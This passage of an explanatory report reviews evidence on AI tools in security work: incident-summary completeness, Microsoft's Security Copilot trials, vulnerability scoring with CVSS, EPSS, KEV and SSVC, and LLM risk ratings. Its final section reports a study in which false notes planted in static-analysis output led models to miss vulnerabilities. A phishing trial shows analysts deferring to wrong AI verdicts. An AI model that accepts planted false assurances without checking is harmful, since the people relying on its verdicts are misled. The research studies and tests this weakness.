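Test questions reveal what the model should look for. Jajodia and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by changing questions such as "Which address scanned the network?" to ones that first asked whether there was any evidence of scanning. The new wording still directs the model to look for scanning, though it no longer assumes that scanning took place. Someone who writes an incident summary has no list of questions and must decide which facts matter. SentinelLABS makes the same criticism of the tests it reviewed, and adds that deciding what to ask and what to ignore is often the hardest part of an analyst's work.

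A direct test of completeness would start with a list of the facts that a good summary should contain. Experts would write the list from the evidence before they saw the summary, and then count how many of the facts it included:

*completeness = required facts in the summary ÷ all required facts*

For the online retailer, the list might contain five facts:

- A service account read the customer database at 02:10.
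- Outbound logs are missing for six hours.
- Nobody knows whether data left the network.
- Nobody knows whether an attacker is still inside.
- The order system is still open.

Suppose a tool writes, "A service account read the customer database at 02:10. The order system remains open. There is no evidence that data left." All three sentences are true, but the summary contains only two of the five facts, so its completeness is 40%.

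The same model might score 100% on a question-answering test about the incident. If someone asked whether the outbound logs were complete, it could search for them and correctly answer no. The summary leaves out the gap because nobody asked about it. The missing facts are the ones the CISO most needs to decide whether to close the order system.

The list of facts depends on judgement, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it. Some facts also matter more than others, so a test could give the important ones more weight or fail any summary that omits a critical one.

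### Microsoft's studies of Security Copilot

Microsoft sells an LLM-based assistant, Security Copilot, and its own staff have tested it in several controlled trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which people from outside the company logged in to a security system set up for the experiment. They summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. Half of them had access to Copilot.

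Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* reports that, among 147 experienced security professionals, those with Copilot included 49% more facts about the incident in their summaries. This comes closer to measuring completeness than a question-answering score does, but a relative increase doesn't show how much is still missing. If people without Copilot included four out of ten important facts, a 49% increase would make that about six, with four still missing.

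Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* gives Microsoft's overall figures from the trial for people new to the work, and Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* gives those for experienced analysts. Microsoft also tested AI tools on administrators, who manage devices, accounts and access rules. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports one such study, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) covers another, on access policies.

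| Participants | Accuracy with AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| New analysts | 44% higher | 26% faster |
| Experienced analysts | 7% higher | 22% faster |
| IT administrators | 35% higher | 30% less time |
| Identity administrators | 48% higher | 43% less time |

Accuracy improved much more for new analysts than for experienced ones, probably because new analysts had more to learn from the tool. The analysts' percentage time savings were larger than the 19% in the Google study, but they cover all the tasks in the trial, not just summaries.

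*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of a Security Copilot agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 outside analysts classified 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and a second saw its verdicts and reasons. The third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

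With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the agent's handling of the queue. The product closes emails it classifies as harmless, so the calculation counts only the time analysts spent on the rest. The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the original set of emails. In a less favourable scenario, with more malicious emails and a less accurate agent, the improvement was about threefold.

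To see how analysts would respond to the agent's mistakes, Bono made some of its verdicts wrong and added plausible explanations for them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same kind of email without the agent. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

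Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, because they will usually agree with it. The result also suggests that a human check is weaker when the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer. The analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, well below the 90% that editors of Google's AI summaries would need to reach. Editing a summary is a different task, so the rates may differ, but a company shouldn't assume that its editors will catch nearly every error.

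There is less evidence from normal work. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, calls field experiments the gold standard but notes that quality and time are hard to measure outside a laboratory. Bono cites earlier research that associates generative AI with improvements in live security operations, but the AI may not have caused them, because organisations that adopt new tools early may also have better staff or procedures. Microsoft (2026) reports that the phishing agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month, but this is one customer's result, with no comparison group.

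Microsoft also describes its phishing trials as independent, but a Microsoft employee wrote the paper that reports the same 77% improvement in accuracy. Rieger and colleagues, who work at British universities, write that data on the effectiveness of commercial tools such as Security Copilot are limited.

Some evidence comes from outside the large vendors. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida, built a different AI assistant and used it in a working SOC for more than a year. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports that productivity improved as analysts adapted the assistant to their own needs. The team was evaluating a tool it had designed with those analysts, so another SOC that bought a finished product might not see the same improvement.

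## How vulnerabilities are scored and ranked

An incident summary describes an attack that has already happened. A risk ranking is mostly about attacks that haven't happened yet.

Most rankings start from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier. Each entry is also called a CVE. In February 2026, 506 approved organisations, including software makers, could add entries (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026, *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*).

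### More vulnerabilities than anyone can assess

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists CVEs and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. NIST added details to almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but couldn't clear its backlog. Since 15 April 2026, it has prioritized CVEs that attackers already exploit and those that affect critical software or software the federal government uses. The others still appear in the database, but often without the added details.

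Growth sped up later in the year. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast 43,757 CVEs for 2026. By June it expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. At VulnCheck's average of 316 new CVEs a day, spending ten minutes on each would take almost seven people working eight-hour days, weekends included.

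AI tools that search code for flaws are probably the main cause. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new CVEs to them, and software makers' figures support this. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google itself had found 401 of the 433.

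Some of the increase comes from better record-keeping. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) attributes almost all of the excess over the February forecast, up to the end of April, to two organisations that had greatly expanded their output. Help Net Security adds that GitHub and VulnCheck had been cataloguing old flaws. But old records can't explain the Chrome figures, or the monthly total's continued rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article about the company's research. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that more people may also be looking for flaws.

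Attackers exploit only a small share of these vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% and added 1,363 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones in 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The evidence on whether exploitation has increased is mixed. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, but Business Standard found no increase in the US government's list by late July.

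### Four ways to score a vulnerability

Security teams commonly use four public systems to pick out the vulnerabilities that matter.

| System | Main inputs | Output | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How an attack works and what damage it can do | A score from 0 to 10 | How severe is the flaw? | Will anyone exploit it? |
| EPSS | Descriptions, published attack code and observed attacks | A probability | Will someone try to exploit it in the next 30 days? | Will they attack this organisation, and what would it lose? |
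| KEV | Evidence of real attacks | Listed or not listed | Has anyone exploited it? | Which listed flaw should we fix first? |
| SSVC | Answers to a few set questions | A recommended action | How quickly should we act? | Which flaw comes first among those with the same action? |

#### CVSS

Version 3.1 is the most widely accepted version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, according to Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*. To produce a base score, an analyst answers eight questions:

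- Can an attacker reach the flaw over a network?
- How complex is the attack?
- What access does the attacker need beforehand?
- Does a user have to do something, such as open a file?
- Can the damage spread beyond the security boundary of the vulnerable component? (CVSS calls this scope.)
- How badly would an attack affect the confidentiality, the integrity and the availability of data or systems? (These are three separate questions.)

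Each answer has a fixed weight. If the damage stays within the boundary, the calculation is:

*exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction*

*impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]*

*score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place*

For a flaw with the worst answer to every other question, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. Each of the three impact weights is 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87. Their sum, 9.76, rounds up to 9.8. Thousands of vulnerabilities have this score.

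CVSS scores depend on the rater's judgement, even though the formula is exact. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which people rated the same vulnerability differently and sometimes disagreed with their own earlier ratings.

#### EPSS

FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Its model's inputs include descriptions of each vulnerability, published exploit code, and attacks that sensors have detected. Every day, the model produces a new probability that each CVE will be exploited.

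An EPSS score of 10% means a 10% chance of observing an attempt to exploit the flaw on some system somewhere, according to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. It isn't the chance that a particular organisation will be attacked. A company that doesn't use the software faces no direct risk from the flaw, whatever the score.

Thirty days is also a short period. Hellsten and colleagues convert the score to a yearly probability by assuming that it stays constant:

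*yearly probability = 1 − (1 − EPSS)^(365/30)*

If a flaw's score stayed at a 3.5% chance of exploitation per month, the chance over a year would be about 35%. This estimate is crude because scores can change quickly, but it shows why a low monthly probability isn't a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired for a year.

#### KEV

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025), CISA adds a vulnerability only when there is clear guidance on how to fix it or reduce the risk, and clear evidence that attackers have exploited it, not just code that demonstrates an attack.

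A KEV listing is therefore a strong reason to act, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,513 CVEs in KEV in February 2026, compared with 4,599 in VulnCheck's broader list. CISA's staff update the catalogue by hand, mostly on US working days, while attackers can be much faster. Clubic reports that VulnCheck recorded an attempt to exploit a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the NVD.

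Many organisations don't finish fixing even a list this short. The security vendor Tenable cites a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

#### SSVC

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization in 2019. It uses a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question and finally to an action. CISA's version asks:

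- Is there no known exploit, public attack code, or active exploitation?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them partial or total control?
- Would the effect on the organisation's mission and on people's well-being be low, medium or high?

There are four possible outcomes. "Track" means the normal repair schedule is fast enough, and another outcome adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means the organisation should repair the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means it should do so as soon as possible.

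CISA publishes assessments of exploitation, automation and technical impact for many CVEs, but each organisation has to judge how a vulnerability would affect its own work. Shimizu and Hashimoto argue that doing this manually takes too much effort when there are thousands of vulnerabilities, so some researchers want LLMs to suggest the assessments.

### One vulnerability in all four systems

CVE-2025-68613 is a flaw in n8n, a program that automates tasks across other applications. The flaw lets someone with an account run their own code on the server. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructs how its scores changed after it appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 19 December 2025.

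After seven days, the vulnerability had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an organisation other than the NVD, and an EPSS score of 3.5%. After 30 days, the NVD had supplied its own answers to the CVSS questions, which produced a score of 8.8. One different answer is enough to cause this gap. If an attacker with an ordinary account can take full control over a network, the formula gives 9.9 when the damage can cross the security boundary and 8.8 when it can't. Over the same period, the EPSS score rose to 63.8%, so the vulnerability became much more urgent by EPSS even though its CVSS score fell.

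CISA added the vulnerability to KEV on 11 March 2026, 82 days after publication. In SSVC, that listing would change the exploitation answer to "active". An analyst might then rate the technical impact as total and decide that attackers can't easily automate the attack because they have to log in first. With those answers, CISA's tree gives "Track" if the effect on the organisation's mission is low, "Attend" if it is medium and "Act" if it is high, so organisations could use the method correctly and still reach different decisions.

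Systems for ranking vulnerabilities often disagree. Hellsten and colleagues describe a study that compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's own index on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four.

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers judge a ranking by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the team selected for repair, and efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

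*coverage = selected and exploited ÷ all exploited*

*efficiency = selected and exploited ÷ all selected*

Repairing every vulnerability would give a team perfect coverage but very low efficiency, while repairing only one that turned out to be exploited would give it perfect efficiency but almost no coverage. Two rankings are easiest to compare when both select the same number of vulnerabilities.

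Shimizu and Hashimoto tested a combined rule on 28,377 CVEs. The rule selects CVEs that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then keeps those with a CVSS score of at least 7. It reached 85.6% coverage, was about 18 times as efficient as selecting by CVSS, and cut the urgent workload by around 95%. However, the researchers took all the EPSS and KEV data from a single date. For older CVEs, these data may already have reflected the attacks that the rule was supposed to predict, so its coverage of future attacks is probably lower.

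### A test with a fixed budget

*Ties at the Top* avoids this problem by using only what was known 30 days after each CVE appeared in the NVD. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed vulnerabilities that were already in KEV, then ranked the rest by CVSS and by EPSS. They selected the top 5% of each ranking, as if a team had time to assess only that many, and counted how many of these CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

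They did this separately for CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and for those published in the first three months of 2026. The last row of the table shows the number that a random selection of the same size would include on average.

| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs in the ranking | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs selected (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| CVEs that CISA later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
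| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Found by neither | 21 | 6 |
| Expected from a random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

In the 2025 data, EPSS had 40% coverage and CVSS 12.5%. Both had low efficiency. A team would have had to assess about 120 CVEs from the EPSS list, or 384 from the CVSS list, for each one that later entered KEV. Both methods did better than chance, but more than half of the CVEs that later entered KEV were on neither list.

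The two lists had only 268 CVEs in common. A team that assessed every CVE on either list would have covered 3,570 and found 19 of the 40. If the team had instead doubled the EPSS list to 10%, it would have covered 3,837 CVEs and found 20, so adding the CVSS list was about as useful as extending the EPSS list.

#### How ties filled the CVSS list

CVSS scores range from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so tens of thousands of vulnerabilities share at most 101 possible scores. In the 2025 data, only 241 CVEs scored above 9.8, filling about an eighth of the list's 1,919 places. A tie-breaking rule selected the other 1,678 from the 3,743 CVEs that scored exactly 9.8.

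Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by putting the oldest CVEs first. Six of the tied vulnerabilities later entered KEV, and this rule selected two of them. Depending on which tied CVEs a team picked, the CVSS list could have found three to nine of the 40. EPSS found 16, so ties don't explain its advantage in 2025.

Ties could explain the result for early 2026. There were 1,434 CVEs with a score of 9.8 and only 589 places for them. The places ran out among the CVEs published on 11 February, so those with the same score published later in the quarter were left out, including one from 11 March that entered KEV. Depending on how the ties were broken, CVSS could have found between one and five of the 11, and breaking them at random would have found 2.6 on average. Its four-to-three lead over EPSS is therefore no evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation better.

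A security product that sorts by CVSS has to break the same ties. It might use the date, the identifier or the order in which a scanner found the flaws, and the person reading the list may not know which. Including every tied CVE would avoid the choice but roughly double the list, from 1,919 to 3,984 in the 2025 data. EPSS probabilities are much finer-grained, and no more than 19 CVEs were tied at the cutoff in any of the 30-day tests.

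#### Limits of the comparison

The source of a CVSS score also affected the results. Most of the scores came from organisations other than the NVD, and without those scores CVSS would have found one of the 40 vulnerabilities in 2025 and none of the 11 in early 2026. The source matters more now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one.

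All the EPSS scores in the study came from version 4. FIRST began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026, after the researchers last ranked CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guesses about 0.025. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and ran the test itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

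KEV is also an imperfect sign of exploitation. Some vulnerabilities the study counted as failures may have been attacked without CISA listing them, and the listing date doesn't show when attacks began. EPSS predicts attempts within 30 days, while the study counted KEV listings over 180 days. The study had only 40 and 11 listings to find, so a few different cases could have changed the percentages considerably.

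By the end of a 30-day wait before ranking, CISA had already added 92 of the 2025 vulnerabilities to KEV, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. A team that ranks new CVEs once a month would be too late for many of the most dangerous ones.

### What the scores leave out

A CVSS base score, an EPSS score and a KEV listing are the same for every organisation. They don't account for which of its machines run the vulnerable software, whether an attacker can reach those machines, or what the business would lose if they failed. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for adjusting a score to local conditions, but someone has to supply the local information.

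In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set repair deadlines according to four factors: whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the vulnerability is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give them. Depending on these factors, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Agencies must also identify and label their publicly exposed machines. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA encourages other organisations to adopt similar policies.

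Of the four factors, exposure depends on the machine and the other three depend on the vulnerability. None measures financial loss, so a public web page with the canteen menu could get the same deadline as an online shop.

### How products add context

Vendors such as CrowdStrike sell products that support this kind of ranking. Products differ, but the process usually has five steps:

1. Scanners, or small programs on each machine, record which machines exist and what software they run. This record is the asset inventory.
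2. The product compares the software versions with the affected versions in CVE entries.
3. It looks up the CVSS score, EPSS score and KEV status of each match.
4. It adds what the organisation has recorded about the machine, such as whether it faces the internet and which business service depends on it.
5. It combines these details into one ranking.

Suppose the online retailer has three vulnerabilities. The product it uses multiplies each vulnerability's EPSS score by a weight from 1 to 5 that reflects how important the affected machine is to the business.

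| Vulnerability | Machine | CVSS | EPSS | Weight | EPSS × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internal test server | 9.8 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | Web server for the order system | 8.8 | 30% | 5 | 1.50 |
| C | Staff training site | 7.5 | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |

Ranking by CVSS would put A first, and ranking by EPSS would put C first. With the weights, B comes first, which makes sense because the retailer loses $0.6m a day when the order system is closed. The web server also stores the password of the service account that read the customer database, so B is one way an intruder could have obtained that password.

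The result depends on a weight that someone chose. If they had given the order system a weight of 2, B and C would have tied at 0.60. The weight also isn't an amount of money, so a result of 1.50 can't be compared with the cost of a repair.

### When the inventory is wrong

Now suppose the web server was once a test machine, and nobody updated its record when the retailer moved the order system onto it. The server's weight is still 1, so B scores 0.30 and falls behind C. If the server is missing from the inventory, B doesn't appear in the ranking, and nothing in the list would prompt the CISO to ask about the server.

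Tenable argues that organisations need to look for new machines continuously, because periodic scans leave gaps. Tenable sells products for this purpose, but the reasoning is sound, since a machine connected the day after a monthly scan could be missing from the ranking for weeks.

Even with a correct inventory, the product can fail to match it to the right CVEs when a CVE entry has no usable list of affected products. Akhoundali and colleagues found that the NVD had given 94,568 of its 332,207 CVEs a low priority for added details by February 2026, before NIST narrowed its criteria further. Other vulnerabilities have no entry to match. As of 5 October 2026, at least 1,983 CVE identifiers had appeared in public without a record in the official list, according to Empirical Security, so tools that rely on that list would have missed them.

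A missing server causes the same problem as the retailer's missing logs, because a search that finds nothing looks like good news. The product could report how many machines it scanned, when it last scanned them and how many programs it couldn't match to a product name. If the retailer's finance team knew of 400 servers and the ranking covered 370, the CISO would know to look for the other 30.

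## How language models rate risks

CVSS and EPSS use fixed types of input. An LLM can also process free text, such as a supplier's questionnaire answers or an engineer's note about a server. If an LLM at the retailer were given a change ticket showing that the order system had moved to a former test server, it could flag the server's weight of 1 as out of date and rate the server as important.

An LLM has no fixed scale for rating risks. When it rates a risk 7 out of 10, no formula defines the 7, and another model may rate the same risk 4. LLMs also usually choose each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same model can give a different rating when asked again.

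### Filling in a decision tree

One way to avoid an undefined scale is to have the LLM answer set questions and use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a result. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting the Priorities* with SSVC, a decision tree that recommends how urgently to repair a vulnerability. They gave four LLMs information about 384 real vulnerabilities and asked them the tree's four questions about each. Ordinary software then used the answers to follow the tree to a recommended action.

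The researchers tried twelve prompting techniques, from a bare instruction to worked examples with reasoning, and ran every prompt three times. They also told the models to imagine working for a country's only electricity company, a supermarket chain or a small-town leisure centre. This came to 165,888 queries.

CISA's published assessments supplied the reference answers for exploitation, automation and technical impact. The researchers set the answer on mission and well-being themselves, as high for the electricity company, medium for the supermarkets and low for the leisure centre. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model gives an answer where it doesn't apply or misses cases where it does. For each question, the table shows each model's score with its best prompt.

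| Question | Gemini Flash 1.5 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Automation | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The prompt made a large difference. On exploitation, GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 with a bare instruction and 0.63 with worked reasoning. The scores in the table are somewhat higher than a company should expect, because it wouldn't know in advance which prompt would work best.

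The low scores for mission and well-being are partly due to the test. The reference answer for the electricity company was "high" for every vulnerability, even one in software that has nothing to do with generating power. A model that answered "low" in such a case might have been right, but the test would count it as a mistake.

Only some mistakes change the recommended action. One example is the n8n flaw from the previous section, at an organisation where an attack would have a high impact on its mission. Attackers exploit the flaw and gain total control, but can't easily automate the attack. Given these answers, CISA's tree recommends "Act". The next table shows what the tree recommends if an LLM gets one answer wrong.

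| Wrong answer | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Attackers can automate the attack | Act (no change) |
| Attackers gain only partial control | Attend |
| There is no known exploit | Track, with closer monitoring |
| The impact on the mission is low | Track |

In this example, the most damaging mistake is on mission and well-being, where all but one of the models had their lowest scores.

Across all prompts and organisations, the models recommended too urgent an action more often than one that wasn't urgent enough.

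| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

A program that always answered "Track" would have been correct 78.7% of the time, well ahead of every model. It would also have missed every urgent vulnerability, so accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a tool. The prompts encouraged models to answer "unknown" when they lacked information, which explains many of the unusable answers. An "unknown" creates work for an analyst but is safer than a guess.

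The models also made little use of the local context. With the reference answers, the share of vulnerabilities marked "Track" fell from 96% for the leisure centre to 48% for the electricity company. Gemini's share fell only from 65% to 60%, and Claude recommended "Act" about 62% of the time for both. In CISA's tree, only a vulnerability that attackers already exploit can lead to "Act", so Claude must have wrongly labelled many as exploited. A tool could use CISA's data to check whether a vulnerability is being exploited, and use the LLM only for questions that depend on local information.

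All four models are old, and the researchers left out more expensive ones to save money. Current models would probably score higher, but a buyer could still run the same check by changing the organisation's description and seeing whether the recommendations change.

### Rating suppliers from 0 to 10

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) reports risk ratings made without a decision tree. Fifty people and five LLMs (ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout) each rated the same 18 scenarios, written for the study. There was one scenario for each of the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices from the Center for Internet Security. In each scenario, a supplier answers a question about its security, and the rater judges the risk from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

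The people's ratings averaged 3.60 and the models' 1.94. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.81, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The table shows seven of the scenarios.

| Subject of the supplier's answer | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Vulnerability management | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| The supplier's own suppliers | 4.0 | 3.1 |
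| Staff security training | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Data recovery | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Hardware inventory | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| User accounts | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose a company investigates any scenario with a rating of 3 or more. It would investigate 17 of the 18 scenarios, all except user accounts, if it used the people's average ratings, but three if it used the models' averages: software inventory, staff training and the supplier's own suppliers. If it used a single model's ratings, it would investigate five scenarios with ChatGPT, three with Gemini and two with each of the others.

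If the company could investigate only the five highest-rated scenarios, it would choose the same five whether it used the people's ratings or the models'. An LLM's ratings may therefore be more useful for choosing what to look at first than for deciding what is safe to ignore.

The two rankings differ more lower down. Hardware inventory was joint sixth for the people but second from last for the models. The supplier had recorded about 98% of its equipment, which apparently lowered the models' ratings, while the people may have given more weight to the unrecorded 2%. The correlation depends heavily on software inventory, which both groups rated highest by a clear margin. Without that scenario, the correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.66.

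Adding 1.66, the average difference, to each of the models' ratings would make the rule select 12 scenarios instead of three, but it would still leave out hardware inventory. A company would do better to describe in words what a 3 or a 7 means, have its own experts rate some past cases, and set the threshold by comparing the model's ratings with theirs. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model.

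### Do the models underestimate risk?

Pinto and colleagues conclude that LLMs systematically underestimate risk. The models gave lower ratings than the people, but the results don't show which group was more accurate. The supplier was fictional, so nobody could check whether it was later attacked. The rating scale had descriptions only at its ends, and most of the supplier's answers were positive, so a rating of 2 could be reasonable.

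The people's ratings also varied, with a standard deviation of 2.44, so a rating of 1.94 is well within the range that individuals gave. Only 21 of the 50 people worked in information security, and most of the others worked in other areas of technology. Senior staff and specialists averaged 3.87. Everyone else averaged 3.12, which wasn't significantly different from ChatGPT's average of 2.92 (p = 0.32). The higher ratings from senior staff are some evidence for the researchers' view, but experienced people can also be too cautious.

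Other tests found errors in the opposite direction. The SSVC models mostly recommended too much urgency. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight LLMs to estimate the CVSS scores of flaws described in 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, where outside researchers earn money for reporting flaws. The correct score was the one the researcher and the software maker had agreed on. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

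The best combinations chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. The tests used older models such as GPT-4o, but Feng and colleagues saw a similar error when they tried a newer one on a few reports. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which was not in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate what had happened from what might happen, the score fell to 4.2.

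One possible reason LLMs underrate the risk from suppliers and overrate the severity of reported flaws is that they give too much weight to the writer's account. Suppliers want to look safe, and bug hunters usually earn more for a severe flaw. No study here tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in other ways, but a CISO should ask who wrote the text behind a rating and what they stood to gain.

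### Different answers from the same model

Pinto and colleagues ran each model five times and reported that its ratings were consistent, but they published only the averages. A company that asks a model once gets a single rating, which may differ from the average. For example, if a model would rate a supplier 2 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, a company with a threshold of 3 would investigate the supplier only if it asked on Tuesday.

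LLMs can report different vulnerabilities when they check the same code more than once. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a tool that used GPT-5 mini checked the same version of an image-processing library ten times with identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 possible flaws, but only 56 of the 243 locations reported across the runs appeared in all ten. On average, three runs together found 76% of the 243 locations, and five found 86%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three runs, although Gemini came close.

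Rating risks is a different task from finding flaws, so the amount of variation may differ, but the remedy is similar. A tool can run the same prompt several times and show the range of ratings as well as the average. A wide range means the rating is unreliable, but a narrow one doesn't prove it is right, because every run could repeat the same mistake.

Asking an LLM to play several different experts may not produce independent estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated experts with human ones on a model of ransomware risk. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. However, the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because the same kind of model was behind all of them.

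A model can even contradict itself within a single response. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small LLM without extra training answered the CVSS questions and also gave a score and a severity label. The score followed from the answers in only 3.4% of cases, and the label matched the score in 37%. Calculating the label from the model's answers raised its accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. But correct arithmetic doesn't fix wrong answers, and calculating the score the same way made it less accurate on average.

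### When the evidence comes from another tool

LLMs often receive the output of other security tools, which can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether LLMs detect such errors in the output of static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. They used 916 pairs of short code samples, each pair containing one version with a known vulnerability and one with the vulnerability repaired. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether code was vulnerable, with or without notes from the analysis tool.

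The researchers made some of the notes false. A false assurance was a note that vulnerable code contained a safety check it lacked. A false alarm was a note that repaired code lacked a check it contained. The researchers compared the effect of each type with that of true notes about the same parts of the code.

Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities with true notes but 64% with false assurances. Four of seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points.

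False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they sometimes improved it. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired code, up from 67% with true notes. The models' written answers suggest this is because they usually looked for a check when a note said it was missing, and found it. They often repeated a false claim that a check was present without looking further. They disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

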